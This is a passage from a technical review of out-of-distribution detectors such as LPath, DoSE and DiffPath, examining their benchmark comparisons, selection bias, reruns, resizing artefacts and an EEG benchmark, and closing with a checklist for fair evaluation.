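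*Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems* (Saxena and Scheinker, 2026) uses an OOD detector to choose between two controllers for a particle accelerator. A reinforcement-learning controller sets 22 magnets quickly but may fail in conditions unlike those it was trained on. The backup controller makes small adjustments and keeps those that improve the beam. It is slower but needs no model of the accelerator. A VAE compresses beam measurements into a three-dimensional code, and the system switches to the backup when the code's squared Mahalanobis distance from the distribution of normal codes exceeds a threshold.

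Saxena and Scheinker use a standard Gaussian as the reference distribution, so the distance is the length of the code, the same as LPath's v. In a simulation, they gradually moved one magnet by a metre. The distance rose from roughly 2–4 for most normal beams to 5–6 for the largest movements, and the reconstruction error rose too.

The paper doesn't report error rates, and the threshold could be difficult to set. If the plotted values are squared distances, as the normal range of 2–4 suggests, about 11% of draws from the reference distribution would exceed 6. A threshold low enough to catch the moved magnet would then often trigger a controller switch when the beam is normal. The 10,000 held-out normal beams would be enough to measure this false-alarm rate directly. They could also be used to calibrate the larger of the distance and reconstruction-error quantiles, since both statistics responded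 to the moving magnet.

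## Judging the evidence against standard baselines

Most of the evidence for path statistics comes from the people who designed the detectors. LPath is a good case to examine because its developers, Huang and colleagues, claim that it clearly beats other VAE-based detectors and is the only one that can compete with detectors built on larger models.

### LPath's main comparison

The table compares the AUROCs of LPath, using a single VAE and COPOD, with those of the plain ELBO and five other methods. Two of those five use diffusion models. DDPM-OOD adds noise to an image and measures how well the model restores it, while LMD hides part of the image and has the model fill it in. A dash marks a missing result.

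| Training data → OOD data | ELBO | Likelihood regret | Hierarchical VAE | DoSE | DDPM-OOD | LMD | LPath |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 0.08 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100 | 0.54 | – | – | 0.57 | – | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| CIFAR-10 → mirrored | 0.50 | – | – | 0.51 | 0.51 | – | 0.53 |
| CIFAR-10 → upside down | 0.56 | – | – | 0.53 | 0.63 | – | 0.61 |
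| SVHN → CIFAR-10 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| SVHN → mirrored | 0.50 | – | – | 0.52 | 0.62 | – | 0.55 |
| SVHN → upside down | 0.50 | – | – | 0.51 | 0.58 | – | 0.56 |
| FashionMNIST → MNIST | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| FashionMNIST → mirrored | 0.63 | – | – | 0.66 | 0.65 | – | 0.65 |
| FashionMNIST → upside down | 0.83 | – | – | 0.75 | 0.89 | – | 0.81 |
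| MNIST → FashionMNIST | 1.00 | – | 1.00 | 1.00 | – | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| MNIST → mirrored | 0.59 | – | – | 0.81 | – | – | 0.65 |
| MNIST → upside down | 0.60 | – | – | 0.83 | – | – | 0.87 |

On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, LPath leads the three best competing methods by at most 0.02, so this pair is no longer useful for comparing good detectors. Near-OOD data could be more useful, but LPath scores poorly on it, with 0.62 against CIFAR-100 and 0.53 against mirrored images.

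DoSE is the only competing method with published results for all 13 pairs. LPath does better than DoSE on eight pairs, worse on two and the same on three, but their averages are close (0.76 for LPath and 0.74 for DoSE). DDPM-OOD has results for nine pairs, on which it averages 0.76 and LPath averages 0.74. LPath is therefore about as accurate as the best competing methods. Its main advantage is that it needs only a small VAE, while the diffusion methods run a large network hundreds or thousands of times per image.

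The missing results make a stronger conclusion hard to support. Of the 65 entries for the five published rivals, 31 are blank, and likelihood regret has only three results. The table also omits some obvious competitors. It has no two-sided likelihood test and no result for *Robust Outlier Detection by De-Biasing VAE Likelihoods*, which corrects a VAE's likelihood for low-level features such as overall brightness and contrast.

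Some published near-OOD results are also better than LPath's. For CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, Heng and colleagues list 0.83 for an energy-based model and 0.736 for complexity correction. However, complexity correction reached only 0.519 on the same pair when they applied it to a diffusion model's likelihood.

The comparison between LPath and DoSE can't isolate the effect of their statistics, because the methods also use different models and different rules for combining the statistics. Huang and colleagues take LPath's lead as evidence that minimal sufficient statistics are the better choice, reasoning that DoSE scored lower even though it used Glow, a stronger model than their VAE. The choice of model can matter more than the choice of detector. On mirrored MNIST digits, Huang and colleagues' VAE scored 0.59 with the ELBO and 0.65 with LPath, while Morningstar and colleagues' VAE scored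 0.839 with plain likelihood. A controlled test would compute both sets of statistics on the same VAE.

### Picking the best result on the test data

Each of LPath's scores is the best test AUROC from many VAEs, a practice Huang and colleagues describe as the convention in earlier work. They used ten code sizes, two kinds of decoder and four versions of the training objective, so each score is the best of 80 if they tried every combination.

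Taking the best of many results inflates a score even when all the configurations are equally good. For example, if every configuration had a true AUROC of 0.58 and chance differences between training runs had a standard deviation of 0.02 (both figures are invented), the best of ten runs would average about 0.61 and the best of 80 about 0.63. The gain from taking the best of 80 is as large as LPath's lead over DoSE on CIFAR-100, even though the detector has not improved.

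Selection also exploits differences that are real but specific to one OOD set. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* tested how large this effect can be, using features from four ImageNet classifiers. It reduced the features to between 32 and 256 principal components, choosing whichever number gave Mahalanobis distance the highest AUROC on the OOD data. This raised the AUROC by more than 0.10 on average, but components chosen to detect one OOD set made detection worse on others. The experiment also computed the components from the OOD data, so it used those data more directly than Huang and colleagues did, and LPath's scores are probably less inflated than this.

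It is unclear whether Huang and colleagues chose one VAE for each training set or a different one for each pair. If they chose by pair, no single detector achieved all the scores in LPath's column. DoSE's column has a milder version of this problem because it appears to give the better of DoSE's two published variants for each pair.

A fairer method would choose the configuration on one OOD set and report results on others, or report the average over all configurations. Choosing the configuration using only normal data is cleaner in principle, but in the brain-scan experiment, choosing by reconstruction error, the obvious criterion, led to one of the worst detectors.

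LPath's results also come without error bars. With 10,000 normal and 10,000 OOD test images, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.5 is only about 0.004. Retraining the VAE is a larger source of uncertainty. Morningstar and colleagues addressed this by training five models on each dataset and running every method on all five. On the difficult pairs, every DoSE run beat every run of each rival. If two methods were equally good and their runs independent, that would happen about once in 252 comparisons.

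Nobody seems to have published an independent replication of LPath. The shorter workshop version comes from Huang and colleagues themselves.

### When someone else runs the detector

DoSE has had an independent rerun, and its results changed a great deal. Bomatter and colleagues applied it to a modern continuous flow instead of Glow. With CIFAR-10 as the training data, the AUROCs were:

| Model | OOD data | Likelihood | Two-sided likelihood | DoSE |
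|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow (original) | SVHN | 0.064 | 0.870 | 0.973 |
| Continuous flow (2026) | SVHN | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.802 |
| Glow (original) | CelebA | 0.914 | 0.848 | 0.976 |
| Continuous flow (2026) | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.432 |

DoSE's advantage over the two-sided likelihood test almost disappears with the new flow. It was 0.103 on SVHN and 0.128 on CelebA with Glow, but is now about 0.01 on both. So for these pairs, the internal statistics that helped with Glow improve very little on the new flow's likelihood alone.

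The cause is probably the model or the preparation of the images rather than a mistake in the new DoSE code, because the plain likelihood, which doesn't use DoSE, also fell from 0.914 to 0.496 on CelebA. Bomatter and colleagues did have to replace Glow's volume term with its continuous equivalent. They also fitted the densities on 10,000 images to save time, after checking that this made little difference. When the training data were SVHN, the two experiments agreed closely, with DoSE scoring 0.988 and 0.984 against CIFAR-10.

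Other detectors' results have been just as uneven. Heng and colleagues used open-source code to rerun both diffusion methods from LPath's table. LMD again reached 0.99 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, but DDPM-OOD scored 0.390, compared with 0.98 in the table. On SVHN against CIFAR-10, complexity correction scored 0.080 with Heng and colleagues' diffusion model and 0.729 with Bomatter and colleagues' flow model.

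A rerun can also treat a method unfairly, especially when a competitor runs it. Morningstar and colleagues reimplemented a likelihood ratio that subtracts a background model. It scored the same as the plain likelihood, 0.064 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN and 0.914 on CelebA, so the background model apparently hardly affected the ranking. That could be a weakness of the method, or the background model may not have suited Glow. To know which, we'd need to see the rerun reproduce the original result on the original model.

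### How resizing can give the answer away

DiffPath had one of the largest changes in results, even though the detector itself stayed the same. Its ImageNet model takes 64 × 64 pixel images. CIFAR-10 images are smaller and CelebA photographs are larger, so the simplest preparation is to enlarge the first and shrink the second. Enlarging blurs an image because it fills in new pixels by averaging old ones, whereas shrinking keeps it sharp. The detector can then separate the datasets by blur alone.

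Heng and colleagues measured this effect. With the simple preparation, DiffPath's AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CelebA was 0.999. When they shrank the CelebA photographs to 32 × 32 and then enlarged both sets to 64 × 64, so that both were equally blurred, the AUROC fell to 0.502. With CelebA as the normal data and CIFAR-10 as OOD, it fell from 0.998 to 0.807. The AUROC didn't change for pairs with the same original size, such as CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

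Without the artefact, the average over 12 pairs fell from 0.942 to 0.850. The higher figure would have put this version of DiffPath nearly level with MSMA, the best rival in the comparison at 0.945, but the lower one puts it behind LMD at 0.865.

Blur is a real difference between two sets of images, and some users would want a detector to detect it, but the 0.999 isn't evidence that DiffPath can tell faces from animals and vehicles. LPath's comparison doesn't have this problem, since the datasets in each pair have the same original image size. Resizing might explain part of DoSE's fall on CelebA, because Bomatter and colleagues shrank those photographs to 32 × 32 to avoid the blur. It can't explain the fall on SVHN, whose images are already that size.

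### A benchmark on brain recordings

Image pairs are a narrow basis for judging detectors intended for hospitals. In August 2026, *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* tested eight methods on two clinical datasets of electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. TUAB has recordings from more than 2,300 people, with each recording labelled normal or abnormal by neurologists. CAUEEG has recordings from 1,122 people with diagnoses of normal cognition, mild impairment or dementia.

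The benchmark cuts the recordings into two-second segments from 19 electrodes, sampled 100 times a second, so each input has 3,800 numbers. Test segments from new patients serve as normal data. Altered copies of the same segments serve as OOD data, and imitate faults that could occur in practice:

- a higher sampling rate than the model expects
- electrodes in the wrong order
- a different reference electrode, or a different scheme for comparing electrodes
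- a filter that removes slow activity
- a filter that removes fast activity

Each alteration has three versions, which run from mild to severe for all but the reference scheme. Four of the methods use a flow trained without labels, and the other four use a classifier. For methods with tunable settings, the benchmark used the values from the original publications, because tuning would have required OOD data.

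The table shows AUROCs on TUAB, averaged over the three versions of each alteration. Classifier confidence, the highest probability that the classifier assigns to any label, represents the four classifier-based methods.

| Alteration | Classifier confidence | Likelihood | Two-sided likelihood | DoSE | Signal in the Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling rate | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.97 |
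| Electrode order | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| Reference scheme | 0.62 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Slow activity removed | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Fast activity removed | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| Average | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.90 |

The likelihood reversal occurs here too. When the filter removed everything above 15 Hz, the likelihood's AUROC was 0.016, so the flow nearly always assigned the damaged recording a higher likelihood than the normal one, just as image models assign higher likelihoods to simple images.

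A two-sided test again improves detection a lot. DoSE adds only 0.02 to it on average, while testing the flow's noise vector adds about 0.2. Looking inside the model therefore helps on these data, but only with the right statistics. Signal in the Noise still scores only 0.604 on the mildest removal of slow activity. The results on CAUEEG were similar, although DoSE was narrowly best on changes of reference and on the most severe removal of fast activity.

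Two people who developed Signal in the Noise also ran this benchmark, so the evidence for the method's lead in both images and EEG comes from the same group. The alterations are synthetic, and the benchmark doesn't test whether a detector would notice a new kind of patient. It also doesn't include a VAE, so LPath and RaPP remain untested on these data.

The benchmark's most useful feature is that it measures what the detector does for the diagnosis. The classifier labelled 80.5% of normal test segments correctly. With an equal number of segments at twice the expected sampling rate mixed in, the accuracy fell to 67.5%, which implies about 54.5% on the altered segments, barely better than a coin toss. The table shows what happened when the system withheld a diagnosis on suspicious segments:

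| Reason for withholding | Normal only: diagnosed | Normal only: accuracy | Mixed: diagnosed | Mixed: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never withheld | 100% | 80.5% | 100% | 67.5% |
| Signal in the Noise | 98.5% | 80.8% | 49.5% | 80.7% |
| Low classifier confidence | 88.1% | 83.8% | 89.2% | 69.3% |
| Either | 86.9% | 84.1% | 43.7% | 84.1% |

Signal in the Noise removed more than 99% of the altered segments and restored the original accuracy. It flagged 1.5% of normal segments against a target of 1%, perhaps because segments from one patient resemble each other and so aren't independent. Among normal segments, its score did little to predict which ones the classifier would get wrong, except for the most extreme 1%. Classifier confidence caught difficult normal segments but missed nearly all the altered ones, so a hospital would want both measures.

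### Whether the scores answer the right question

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that better benchmarks won't fix the underlying problem. Users want to know whether an input came from a different distribution, but a classifier's confidence measures how sure it is of the label, and feature distance measures how unusual the input's features are. Those measurements don't always answer the user's question. A classifier trained to tell cats from dogs may give an aeroplane dog-like features and confidently label it a dog, because its training didn't require it to represent what makes an aeroplane different.

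The paper's experiments are mostly on classifiers. In one, a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks had to detect dogs, and Mahalanobis distance on its features scored 0.537. In another, the researchers trained a linear classifier on the features of both normal and OOD images to estimate how well a detector with perfect knowledge could do with those features. Even with features from DINOv2 ViT-G/14, a very large image model, the classifier's AUROC was more than 0.05 short of perfect on a difficult OOD set. The paper calls the remaining error irreducible, which is too strong because a nonlinear classifier might find differences in the same features that a linear one misses.

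The objection to generative models is that they estimate only the density of normal data, while the best score also depends on the density of OOD data. The paper gives an example in which a worse model of the normal data is a better detector. The normal data come from a Gaussian with mean 0 and the OOD data from a Gaussian with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. A perfect model of the normal data flags values far from 0 on either side and gets an AUROC of 0.855. A terrible model, with its mean far to the left, flags the highest values and gets 0.921.

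Similar results appeared with real images. The researchers fitted Gaussians to a classifier's features, then deliberately made the fit worse by moving the covariances towards the identity matrix. Detection improved steadily as they did so. Among flows of different sizes trained on CelebA, those with better likelihoods weren't consistently better at detecting CIFAR-10.

I find the argument convincing as a case against any guarantee, but less convincing as a case against using these detectors. In the Gaussian example, the terrible model scores higher only because the OOD data happen to lie on the right. If their mean were −2 instead, its AUROC would fall to 0.079, while the accurate model would still score 0.855. Someone who doesn't know where the OOD data will be should prefer the accurate model. The covariance experiment has the same limitation, because a builder without OOD data couldn't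 know that making the fit worse would help.

The EEG benchmark supports the objection to classifiers, whose scores were close to guessing on most alterations. It is less favourable to the wider claim about generative models, because its best detector was a test on a generative model's noise. That test comes closer to the user's question because it checks whether the input could plausibly be a draw from the training distribution. But like any path statistic, it misses OOD inputs whose scores are typical of the training data.

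### A checklist for a fair test

The steps below apply to natural shifts and accidental damage. Good results on those do not show that a detector would also detect inputs designed to look normal.

1. Choose the code size, layers, statistics and combination rule before looking at the OOD test data. If the choice needs OOD examples, take them from a dataset that doesn't appear in the results.
2. Train at least five models with different random seeds and report how much the scores vary. An interval that only resamples the test images, like those of Bomatter and colleagues, leaves out this variation.
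3. Run every detector on the same trained models. Before reporting a poor score for a rival, check that the code reproduces its published result on the original model.
4. Include the two-sided likelihood test as a baseline. If the path statistics can't beat it, they aren't worth recording.
5. Use both near- and far-OOD data, swap the normal and OOD datasets where possible, and report each pair separately. LPath's average of 0.76 combines scores from 0.53 to 1.00.
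6. Shrink all images to the smallest original size before any enlargement. Then check whether a simple measure of blur or the PNG file size can already separate the two sets.
7. Set a threshold on held-out normal data and report the false alarms and missed OOD inputs at that threshold. If the detector protects another model, also report how many of that model's errors it prevents.
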